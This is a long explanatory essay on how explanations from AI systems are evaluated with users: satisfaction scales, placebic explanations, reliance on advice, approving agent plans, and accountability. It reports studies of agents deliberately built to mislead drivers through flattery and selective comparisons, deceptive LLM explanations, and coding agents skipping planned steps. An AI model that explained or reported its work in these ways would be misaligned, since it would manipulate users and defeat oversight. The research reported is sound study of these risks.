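People still find one another's explanations very useful. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematician, argue in an article for Warwick Business School that this is because people don't take explanations at face value. They ask further questions, challenge the answers and notice when someone contradicts an earlier statement. Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way, which they call interactive explainability. Users would ask what the system would do if some assumption changed, have it justify its answers, compare its responses to related questions, and confront it with contradictions.

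*Talking Back* (2025) describes a manager who says that one candidate got a job because of a PhD and many publications. Another time, the manager says that someone got a job because of industrial experience and large grants. Both explanations may be true, because different things can matter in different cases. But a colleague can ask the manager to justify the apparent contradiction, or ask who would get the job if one candidate had the publications and another had the experience. The answer may reveal a rule that neither explanation mentioned.

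SAM's owner, after reading that SAM chose the bus because it was quickest, could similarly ask, "Would you have suggested walking if that had been quicker?" If SAM says yes, its answers are consistent, but both would be false if SAM took the first available option on its list. Only a rerun with different travel times would reveal this.

Such checks are easier with software than with people. A researcher can rerun a program with one detail changed and no memory of the first run, whereas someone asked to choose stockings a second time will remember the first. Questions are most useful when the answers predict something the questioner can test. If those predictions aren't tested, cross-questioning mainly rewards a system for giving consistent answers, and the success of GPT-4.5 in live conversations suggests that language models can be good at that.

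Chater and Myers acknowledge much of this. They note that people can assume other people think roughly as they do, but that this is less safe to assume of an AI system. They also accept that a system could pass every check and still be unreliable or deliberately deceptive, and that studying its internal workings remains important for safety. Their article is an argument and reports no experiment on whether cross-questioning helps users. Cross-questioning would also take time, and few people would do it for something as minor as a bus ticket, so developers or auditors would probably have to do much of the testing for them.

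## What do user studies measure, and which measures can be trusted?

A user study is an experiment that measures how an explanation affects the people who receive it. Only an experiment can show whether cross-questioning a system, or any other kind of explanation, helps its users. The studies of SAM's bus ticket, the Frogger rationales and the parent's afternoon were all user studies.

Such experiments are less common than the field's aims would suggest. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned testing with people in their titles or abstracts, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested a method on anyone. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search terms included phrases such as "user feedback" and "human evaluation" but not "user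 study", the usual name for these experiments. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that one in five had evaluated their methods with users.

The 128 papers also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Others did little more than ask people whether a method was explainable, or compared the method with an explanation with obvious mistakes.

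### What researchers ask and what they observe

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, describe a chain of effects that much of the field takes for granted. In their account, a good explanation satisfies users and improves their mental model, meaning their understanding of how the system works. The better mental model then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Any link could fail, so each needs its own measure. Here are five common measures, with items adapted to SAM.

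| Measure | Sample item or task |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate from 1 to 5: "This explanation of how SAM works has sufficient detail." |
| Mental model | Find the mistakes in a description of how SAM chooses a route. |
| Prediction | It is raining and a bicycle is free. What will SAM do next? |
| Task performance | Get home by six with SAM's help, while researchers record delays and mistakes. |
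| Workload | "How mentally demanding was the task?" |

Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand a system, so their scale is designed to measure a feeling. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) reports that the scale has eight statements, each with five levels of agreement. To check whether good explanations score higher than bad ones, Hoffman and colleagues asked eight volunteers from their own institute to rate explanations of things like cruise control and hurricane forecasts. The good explanations did score higher, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The bad ones were also easy to recognise, because they were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements. The test therefore can't show whether an explanation that is fluent and true but uninformative would score low.

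Asking users to rate more qualities of an explanation may not add much information. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analysed ratings of explanations in 30 scenarios. Ratings of completeness, consistency, trust and several other qualities mostly rose and fell together, so people may have been reporting the same general impression several times.

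To measure a mental model, researchers can ask participants to draw a diagram of the system, explain it in their own words, or spot mistakes planted in a description. They compare the answers with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues break down an expert's account of cruise control into six statements, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A participant who mentions three of them would score 50% for completeness. This analysis is slow, and different tests can disagree. Hoffman and colleagues cite one study in which participants who drew better diagrams did not make better predictions, and another in which people could run a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding how it worked.

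Prediction tasks are quicker. Hoffman and colleagues recommend that participants also state how confident they are and give their reasons, which would reveal lucky guesses. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, describe a harder version, in which people see what a system did and why, then work out what would have to change for it to do something else. (Simulatability scores for language models come from the same kind of task.)

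Wachowiak and colleagues point out that different measures of task performance, such as speed and accuracy, can conflict. An explanation that serves as a safety check may slow people down while preventing errors. Workload also matters, because every explanation takes effort to read, whether or not it turns out to be useful. The workload question in the table comes from the NASA-TLX, a widely used questionnaire that also covers effort, time pressure and frustration.

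### Real work, simplified tasks and no people at all

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017):

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do their real work with the system. To evaluate a diagnostic system, for example, doctors would make diagnoses with its help, and researchers would compare their performance with a reasonable baseline.
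- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified version of the task.
- **Functionally grounded:** no people take part. A program calculates some property that supposedly makes explanations easier to understand, such as their length.

For SAM, the first level might mean following real owners for a month and counting how many unwanted tickets they cancel. The experiment with the imaginary phone and most of the studies with games and puzzles belong to the second level. According to *Explaining Explanations* (2018), the main reason for choosing this level is that the intended users are hard to find.

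A simplified task is informative only if its results carry over to the real one. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* that they often don't. A common proxy task is to predict what a system will decide, when the real task is to make good decisions with the system's help. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that neither success at the proxy task nor people's own ratings was a good guide to how well people and the system would perform together, so researchers should measure that performance directly. But prediction is sometimes the real task, as when SAM's owner wants to know what SAM will do tomorrow.

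### Making people better at the task

Donald Michie, an early British AI researcher, proposed a demanding standard in 1988. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises it as three kinds of machine learning. A weak learner uses data to improve its predictions. A strong learner can also express what it has learned in symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner can teach what it has learned to a person, who then does better at the task than they would have by studying the data alone.

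Michie did not propose a way to measure this, as *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) notes. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, use a simple difference:

explanatory effect = average score with the machine's explanation − average score after learning from examples alone.

Both groups answer new questions, so memorising the examples isn't enough. A negative result means that the explanation did harm.

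In the first experiment to meet Michie's standard, students had to find a rule in an invented branch of chemistry. Only one of 22 worked it out from examples. When the others saw the rule that a program had learned, their average score on a similar test roughly tripled.

Ai and colleagues then disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players win by controlling three territories on one island or three with the same resource. They had found no consistent effect with the ordinary game, partly because adults already played it well. A program learned rules for winning, which the researchers turned into text and pictures. For example, to win in two moves, a player should choose a territory that leaves the opponent with no threats and gives the player two, because the opponent can block only one.

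The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online who had scored neither very high nor very low beforehand. Half received explanations during training. The explanations made no difference for positions that could be won in one move and helped significantly for two-move wins, but people did worse on three-move wins after receiving them. The rule for three-move wins was much longer and required players to keep several future boards in mind. Ai and colleagues propose a "cognitive window" to account for this pattern. In their account, an explanation harms performance if it is too complex to take in, and doesn't help if applying it takes as much thought as solving the problem without it.

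The wording in these early experiments came from templates, and experts had to write new ones for every subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried language models instead in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Participants had to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test, the one that comes closest to halving the number of possible faults. They then faced similar problems with blocked water pipes and ordered lists of numbers. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 learned from examples alone, 62 also received explanations from language models, and 42 received short ones written by experts.

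Neither kind of explanation significantly improved scores in any of the three subjects. Yet three language models, two of which had helped write the generated explanations, had rated those explanations above hand-written templates, including some that had helped people in earlier experiments. Their ratings were therefore a poor guide to what people would learn. Language models have also been lenient judges of agents' reports. Among the 56 participants who started well, the short expert explanations did help with circuits, but this finding comes from an additional analysis of smaller groups and needs confirmation. The models that wrote the explanations are also old by now.

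Michie's criterion is hard to satisfy with an empty explanation, so it is one of the more trustworthy standards when the aim is to teach. It is less useful for SAM's owner, who wants to know about a ticket and doesn't want to get better at planning journeys. It also doesn't test faithfulness, since a chess book can make someone a better player without describing how any program chooses its moves.

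### Explanations that tell people nothing new

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives its recipient no new information. The term comes from a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which someone asked to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies". Everyone in the queue had to make copies, but people often accepted this reason when the request was small. They paid more attention to the reason when the request was larger.

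Researchers have since tried placebic explanations with AI systems, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews the mixed results. In a small study of an app that recommended food, placebic explanations raised people's trust about as much as real ones. In another study, placebic explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. With an image classifier that highlighted parts of pictures, however, people responded differently to meaningful and meaningless highlighting.

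The same three researchers had earlier tested placebic explanations on chess players in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025). They recruited people online who knew the rules of chess and gave them up to ten practice puzzles, then five test puzzles without help. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. When participants made a wrong move during practice, a software assistant showed them the right one. One group received no explanation. A second received a placebic one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which they already knew because the assistant always recommended the best move. A third received an informative one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn".

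The score for each puzzle rewarded both speed and accuracy:

score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × number of seconds).

Someone who solved a puzzle with two moves in 50 seconds would score 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1.

| Average score | No explanation | Placebic | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Test | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |

In the test, the informative group did significantly better than the placebic group, but not significantly better than the group without explanations. During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group without explanations, which is odd because placebic explanations teach nothing. Shymanski and colleagues suggest that these explanations gave people confidence. Another possible reason is that the groups differed in skill from the start, since the study relied on people's own descriptions of their level, which were unrelated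 to their scores.

Afterwards, participants rated how satisfied they were with the practice and with the assistant, and how much the explanations had helped them understand. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. A study that used only the questionnaire would have missed the difference in learning.

People given placebic explanations were no more satisfied than people given none, so the results do not support the abstract's claim to have demonstrated that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality. Shymanski and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper and suggest that the messages may have annoyed people, because each one briefly blurred the rest of the screen.

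Before comparing scores, the researchers removed 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles because people hadn't finished them, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes. They removed similar shares from all three groups, but the results describe only the more successful attempts, which came from 70 people. The study also had about 30 questionnaires per group, so the lack of a significant difference in satisfaction doesn't prove that the groups were equally satisfied.

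Their next experiment, in *Beyond Satisfaction*, dealt with some of these problems. In it, 189 people chose the best age for imaginary Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. Those who claim later get larger monthly payments but for fewer years. A placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the person the most money in the long run, while an informative one added that the person would live long enough to benefit from the larger payments.

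In the test, people who had received informative explanations were off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebic group and 2.87 for the group without explanations. Again, the informative group did significantly better than the placebic group but not the group without explanations. It earned significantly larger bonuses than both, but the bonus for each choice fell to zero at an error of four years, so larger errors did not reduce it further.

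The researchers also tested whether the two kinds of explanation were equally satisfying, which they defined as a difference of less than half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction with the assistant met this standard. For satisfaction with the practice, and for how well people felt the explanations helped them understand, the results showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. These two ratings were higher among people who did well in the test. Participants filled in the questionnaire after seeing how they had done, so they may partly have been rating their own success.

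Shymanski and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a baseline for future studies. Like a dummy pill in a drug trial, a placebic explanation can separate the effect of receiving a message from the effect of its content. But studies also need a group that receives no explanation, to show that an explanation is worth reading at all. Comparing only the two kinds of chess explanation would have shown a clear benefit from the informative kind, although part of the difference may have come from the placebic kind doing harm.

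### Two sentences under different standards

The researchers wrote both chess sentences, although participants saw them as messages from the assistant. This makes the sentences useful for comparing the standards people use to judge explanations.

| Standard | "This move is the most advantageous" | "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation test | A human wrote it | A human wrote it |
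| Satisfaction | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Learning | Lower test scores for this kind | Higher test scores for this kind |
| Faithfulness | Probably true, but uninformative | True of the position, but nobody tested its role in the choice |

An imitation test can't rank the sentences, because people wrote both, and a judge who thought the first sounded more like a machine would be wrong. A satisfaction scale doesn't separate them either, at least with this number of people. Only the test puzzles showed that one kind of sentence taught players more than the other.

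Faithfulness is harder to judge. A typical chess program evaluates possible moves and picks the one with the highest value, so "This move is the most advantageous" may quite accurately describe how it chooses. The program may have no concept of a fork, but its choice could still depend on one, since it would calculate that the king has to move and that the pawn can then capture the rook. To check this, a researcher could move the rook to a square where the pawn no longer attacks it and see whether the program still recommends the same move. If the recommendation changed, the fork sentence would have identified something the choice depended on. "This move is the most advantageous" would be true of any move the program recommended, so it could not help anyone predict the recommendation.

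The experiment had no such check and didn't need one, because its purpose was to teach chess. If a company instead wanted to show regulators how its program chose moves, the higher test scores would be no evidence that the fork sentence was faithful.

### Why good user studies are hard to run

The most basic limitation, as Wachowiak and colleagues state, is that neither people's opinions nor their performance can establish whether an explanation is faithful. The explanations participants see also often don't come from a system at all. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Silva, Schrum and colleagues, 2022) compared seven types of explanation, and no explanation, as 286 people answered questions about short texts with a virtual assistant's help. People rated some types, including descriptions of what would have led to a different answer, as more explainable than a list of probabilities.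 But the researchers had prepared all the explanations by hand to make sure they were good, so the study compares the formats at their best. A real system might produce much worse explanations in the formats people rated highly.

It also shows how much work such studies can take. Silva and colleagues first ran pilot studies with 54 people, which taught them to pay more, screen participants with a quiz and rewrite some explanations. The main study had 286 people, but its eight conditions still averaged only about 36 each. Studies with the intended users are even harder. Suh and colleagues found that many researchers had recruited students to test explanations meant for doctors, pilots or security experts, and that many papers didn't report participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. That relationship matters because a colleague who knows which method is new may be inclined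 to prefer it.

### Measuring explanations without people

In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Rosenfeld (2021) argues that the field should rely more on measures that a program can compute. User studies are hard to run, and researchers may unintentionally design them to confirm what they already believe. Rosenfeld's deeper objection is to studies of explanations that a separate program produces after the fact, using simpler logic than the system itself. If participants like such an explanation, it is unclear what the study has evaluated, because the system doesn't use that logic.

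Rosenfeld proposes four measures:

- **D** is the difference in performance between a complex system and the best system that people can read directly. If a complex cancer detector is 99.5% accurate and a readable one is 95.5% accurate, D is four percentage points. The smaller this gap, the weaker the case for using the complex system and having to explain it.
- **R** is a penalty for the number of rules in an explanation. It equals λ × (number of rules − c), where c is the number of rules allowed free of charge and λ is the cost of each extra one. If λ is 0.005 and c is 1, five rules cost 0.02, so the readable detector's 95.5% would count as 93.5%.
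- **F** is a similar penalty for the number of inputs that an explanation draws on.
- **S** is a penalty for instability. Researchers make small changes to the data and measure how similar the explanations remain.

Rosenfeld claims that these measures can't suffer from confirmation bias because they don't depend on anyone's reactions. Wachowiak and colleagues reply that researchers still make subjective choices about which measures to use, how to set them and how much weight to give each. For example, a researcher who favours a method with six rules can set c to 6. Wachowiak and colleagues also question the assumption that simpler is better, citing a study in which people preferred complex explanations that mentioned several causes. Silva and colleagues add that nobody has thoroughly tested with people whether such measures reflect human understanding.

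The chess sentences show how a computed measure can go wrong. "This move is the most advantageous" names no pieces and fits every recommendation, so it would score very well on simplicity and perfectly on stability. Rosenfeld mentions a test that could expose it, in which researchers scramble the correct answers in a system's training data and compare the explanations before and after. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the system has learned.

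Rosenfeld still suggests using user studies to set values such as λ and to decide how large a D is acceptable. Computed measures could then save some of the expense by ruling out poor candidates early. For example, researchers can reject a decision tree with thousands of rules without recruiting participants, because it is too long to read.

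## Do explanations help people decide when to rely on an AI system?

When SAM suggests taking the bus, its owner has to decide whether to accept. Researchers use "over-reliance" for following a system that is wrong and "under-reliance" for overruling one that is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both.

| | User follows | User overrules |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | appropriate | under-reliance |
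| System is wrong | over-reliance | appropriate |

Suppose SAM is right 80 times out of 100, and two owners each follow it 80 times. One follows all 80 good suggestions and overrules all 20 bad ones. The other follows 60 good suggestions and all 20 bad ones. Both rely on SAM equally often and might report the same level of trust, but the first owner makes 100 right choices and the second makes 60.

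A rise in average trust doesn't show that an explanation has helped. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants' average trust was 3.99 out of 5 with full explanations and 3.41 with little or no explanation, but those scores can't show whether the system deserved the extra trust.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, counted all four outcomes. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave a verdict on each car, and the researchers chose the cars so that it was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only this verdict, and others also got an explanation. A third group saw two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the technical details, each with its own explanation. (A fourth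 group saw all the verdicts without explanations.)

| Share of all decisions | Verdict only | Verdict explained | Three verdicts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 50.8% | 53.9% | 58.0% |
| Overruled correct advice | 24.2% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| Followed wrong advice | 14.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% |
| Overruled wrong advice | 10.9% | 10.0% | 8.9% |
| Right decisions in total | 61.8% | 63.9% | 66.9% |

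Explanations significantly improved people's decisions, but apparently by making them more likely to follow advice in general rather than better at spotting bad advice. Between the first column and the last, people followed correct advice more often by 9.6 percentage points and wrong advice more often by 8.4. This helps when the advice is usually right, but if people had behaved the same way with a system that was right only 40% of the time, their share of right decisions would have fallen slightly, from 53.4% to 52.2%.

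Even the most successful group was right less than 75% of the time, the rate a person would have achieved by accepting every verdict. Among people who saw only the overall verdict, under-reliance caused more wrong decisions than over-reliance did.

Showing people separate verdicts based on the photographs and the technical details made them follow the advice more often when the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had made sure the advice was no more accurate in those cases, but participants had no obvious way of knowing this. Outside the experiment, such agreement might be a good reason to trust the advice.

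*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar effect with factual questions. Its 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from Theta, a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Right answers overall |
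|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. (People agreed more with wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

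More persuasive wording doesn't seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but no kind of explanation changed their accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, explanations increased agreement with wrong predictions at least as much as with right ones. Extremely persuasive explanations mainly made people slower to decide.

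*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who received AI advice with explanations performed 0.52 standard deviations better than people without any help, but only 0.09 better than people who received AI advice alone. If scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with explanations would outscore one with AI advice alone about 52.5% of the time. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.28 in the studies with the highest risk of bias and 0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in those with the lowest. No type of explanation did reliably better than the others.

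Mishra and colleagues cite experiments from before language-model assistants in which explanations made people accept correct and incorrect advice alike. They also describe "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that its advice is harder to accept without thinking. This reduced over-reliance, but people had to put in more effort.

### Showing what an agent plans, why, and what it expects

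Those experiments were about single answers. For agents that act, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the situation awareness-based agent transparency model in 2014. It divides what an agent can show its supervisor into three levels:

1. What the agent is doing and planning ("I'm buying a ticket for the number 12").
2. Its reasons ("It's raining and there is no bicycle").
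3. What it expects to happen, and how sure it is ("You should be home by 17:40, but this bus is often late").

In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado and colleagues, people managing several unmanned vehicles performed better when the display covered more of these levels, and their workload did not increase.

However, adding reasons does not always improve performance. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (2012), Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues reported an experiment in which 16 people each worked with a software agent. Each pair had to find coloured blocks in a set of rooms and deliver them in a given order, but the partners could not see each other. The agent always announced what it saw and did. In one of two rounds it also gave its goal, such as going to a room to look for an orange block.

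The teams took 596 seconds on average with these explanations and 593 without them. Yet people felt they had a better idea of what the agent was doing when it explained itself, rating their understanding 6.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 when it didn't. Fifteen of the 16 thought the agent gave the right amount of information when it explained itself, compared with six when it didn't.

Harbers and colleagues suggest several reasons why the teams were no faster. The explanations may have taken as much time to read as they saved, and people could often guess the agent's goal from its actions. Several participants correctly assumed from the start that the agent would cooperate, so learning its reasons gave them little cause to change their own behaviour. Colour mix-ups and bad luck in finding blocks may also have hidden a small benefit.

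### Approving a plan that looks right

An agent's plan can also work like an explanation, because it shows users what they are about to approve. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge such plans. 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. Depending on their group, they could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or neither.

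One task was to make two currency trades. A tutorial had explained that the assistant could carry out only one action per step, but the assistant's plan put both trades into a single step, so one trade never happened. In the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 89% and 80% of people still trusted it to produce the right result, although it failed every time.

When people could edit this plan, the success rate rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But editing made four other plans worse on average, three of which had been good to begin with. Approving each action helped most with a trip to Japan, where the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The task succeeded 6% of the time when the assistant worked alone and 23% when people checked its actions, so most people still let the error through. Across all six tasks, neither editing plans nor approving actions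 reliably improved the results, and people who did both found the work more demanding.

He and colleagues conclude that plausible plans led people to trust the assistant when they shouldn't have. The currency task supports this, but the study's general measure of trust is less convincing. It counted people as wrong whenever they trusted an imperfect plan, even if the plan usually worked. The credit card plan, for example, was imperfect but produced the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. The measure also counted people as right to trust the plan for the Japan trip, which was good on paper but rarely led to the right booking.

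Experienced users take similar shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, although coding agents often skip steps in their plans. A summary of what an agent has already done can also encourage over-reliance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people over-relied on an agent even more when the display emphasised the overall process instead of the individual steps.

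### Explanations designed to mislead

The assistant's plans misled people by accident, but in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) built agents to mislead people on purpose, using research on the explanations people like. They imagined a shop owner who pays for a navigation system to send drivers past the shop. Fifty people chose a route on a map showing each route's travel time. An agent then recommended a route that was typically longer, and people could change their choice.

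The paper describes four of these agents:

- The exhaustive agent gave a long and truthful account of things like traffic signals and the shape of the land, but none of it was informative.
- The contrastive agent compared its recommendation only with routes that were even slower.
- The statistical agent discussed general formulas for distance and speed.
- The sociable agent flattered people, for example by praising their taste.

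The exhaustive and contrastive agents changed people's choices more than 43% of the time, compared with 15% for the statistical agent and 18% for the sociable one. 44 of the 50 participants changed their route at least once. When asked which agent they would install in their own car, 40% chose the exhaustive one and 38% the contrastive one.

The contrastive agent's success is a problem for designers who follow Miller's advice to answer the question "why this rather than that?" Whoever chooses the alternative can make almost any recommendation look good by comparing it with something worse. This is harder in the planning systems described earlier, where the user names the alternative.

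Masters and colleagues recommend that designers:

- present only relevant information
- help users make their own comparisons instead of making comparisons for them
- keep human-like qualities to a minimum and remind users that the system is not their friend
- make the full data behind a decision available on request.

To test this advice, they built an agent that followed it but still recommended the wrong route. The agent gave no explanation and listed the routes in a table, ranked by speed. It changed people's choices only 10.7% of the time. Because it differed from the other agents in several ways, the test can't show which piece of advice was responsible. Masters and colleagues go further and argue that systems should, where possible, give people neutral information without a recommendation.

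Changing routes wasn't necessarily a mistake. A driver may have good reasons to take a slower road, and a mention of traffic signals may have led people to think the agent had information the map didn't show. Questions of fact may provide stronger evidence. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

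### When explanations do help

An explanation can only help someone catch a mistake if it gives them a way to notice it. This suggests three conditions for improving reliance:

- The user can check the explanation with little effort.
- Checking it would expose an error if there was one.
- The user has a reason to make the effort.

Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim themselves than on whether they got an explanation. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites evidence that people over-rely on AI less when checking takes less effort.

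The experiment with Theta fits the account well. Sources gave people something to check and were the only addition that reduced agreement with wrong answers. Some explanations also contained contradictions that people could use to spot a wrong answer. For example, Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained such a contradiction, and with 83.3% when it didn't. Only three questions had such explanations, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

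How much sources help also depends on whether users make the effort to open them, and 189 of Theta's 308 participants never opened one. Several of those 189 wrote that an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources, so links could encourage over-reliance among people who never follow them.

The explanations of car prices and students' results were probably much harder to use. They could point to a car's mileage or a student's study time, but participants could already see those facts. To catch a mistake, participants would have needed to know what similar cars sell for or how similar students did.

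People might learn when to rely on an AI system if they found out afterwards whether they or the AI had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for this effect in 74 earlier studies. They compared people working with AI against the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better. When people received explanations but no feedback on the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. With both explanations and feedback, it did better by 0.30, although the plausible range is −0.18 to 0.48. Only ten of the studies had given feedback, and none had varied it experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

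Explanations do not always help, even when people get feedback. In Marusich's experiment, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, but explanations still did not make them more accurate. Twenty decisions may have been too few to learn from. Feedback may also help little if nothing in the explanations distinguishes good predictions from bad ones.

The misleading route recommendations are the hardest case for this account to explain. People often chose the recommended route even though they could see at a glance from the travel times on the map that it was slower. The only explanation this account offers is that they had no reason to care, since everyone received the same £5 and nobody had to drive the route. That is plausible, but it remains a guess because the experiment didn't vary the payment.

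People at work have more at stake but less time. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved an agent's requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. *Waypoint* cites a study in which checking took 22.4% of session time. It also cites one that linked repeated exposure to agents' code changes with more approvals and fewer detailed comments. Those reviewers may have become careless, or learned that the code was usually good.

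In the currency task, only people who remembered a technical rule could see the flaw in the plan. In the group that left everything to the assistant, 11% distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the result once the assistant had carried it out. To make checking easier, He and colleagues therefore suggest having an agent simulate the whole task first, so that users can see the outcome before they decide whether to step in. They have not tested this, and about half the people in that group did not notice that a trade was missing even after seeing the result.

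## What must an explanation contain for someone to be held to account?

People often learn of an agent's mistake only after it has acted, and they may then want someone to answer for it. This requires more than transparency, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) defines in its technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 as communicating appropriate information about a system to the people it concerns. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a regulator or an employer. The forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.

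A company can be transparent without being accountable. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, asked people to rank things an AI system could offer alongside its answers. Most of the options would give people something to read, such as the system's instructions, a "nutrition label" describing its data and known risks, or the results of independent audits. Only "recourse" would let them report a harmful answer or request a review, and it doesn't guarantee a reply.

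An agent can write an explanation, but it can't pay compensation or lose its job. Lima and colleagues cite scholars who argue that punishing an AI system would be meaningless because it can't suffer. A person or an organisation therefore has to answer to the forum, and whatever the agent wrote is part of the evidence.

### Three questions about a decision

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, looked at what American law demands when people have to explain their decisions. The group included lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists. They found little consistency in when the law requires an explanation but a fair amount in what it has to contain. In their view, an explanation should let an observer work out how much a particular input influenced the result, which means answering at least one of these questions:

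- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

If a bank refuses someone a loan, the first question is which factors led to the decision, and the answer might be income and payment history. The second is whether a particular factor changed the outcome, which matters when the bank holds information with both proper and improper uses. To find out whether race affected the refusal, an investigator can submit the same application with only the race changed. The third is whether the bank treats similar applicants consistently. It may take income into account but shouldn't give it more weight for one applicant than for a similar one.

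None of this requires access to the bank's code. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare getting an explanation from a system to questioning a person, which doesn't require tracing signals through the person's neurons. A company can therefore answer without revealing trade secrets, but it must plan ahead. A doctor who never wrote down the reasons for a diagnosis can still give them later, but if a program has deleted its inputs, nobody can test its decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore want designers to store the data from each decision so that someone can reconstruct and probe the decision later.

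They also warn that a sensitive fact may still play a part after it is removed from the inputs. A program can infer someone's age or sex from shopping patterns, so testers need the sensitive fact itself to check whether the program has found a substitute for it.

Explanations cost time and money, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues don't want them for every decision. They describe three conditions under which society usually expects one:

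- The decision affected someone other than the person who made it. People who lose their own savings owe nobody an account of their strategy, but an investor who loses a client's money may.
- Knowing about an error would be useful, for example because the injured party could get compensation or the decision-maker could do better next time.
- There is some reason to suspect an error. The inputs may look wrong, as when a surgeon postpones an operation because of the phase of the moon, or the result may make no sense, as when a driverless car swerves off an empty road. The decision-maker may also have had a motive to abuse its position.

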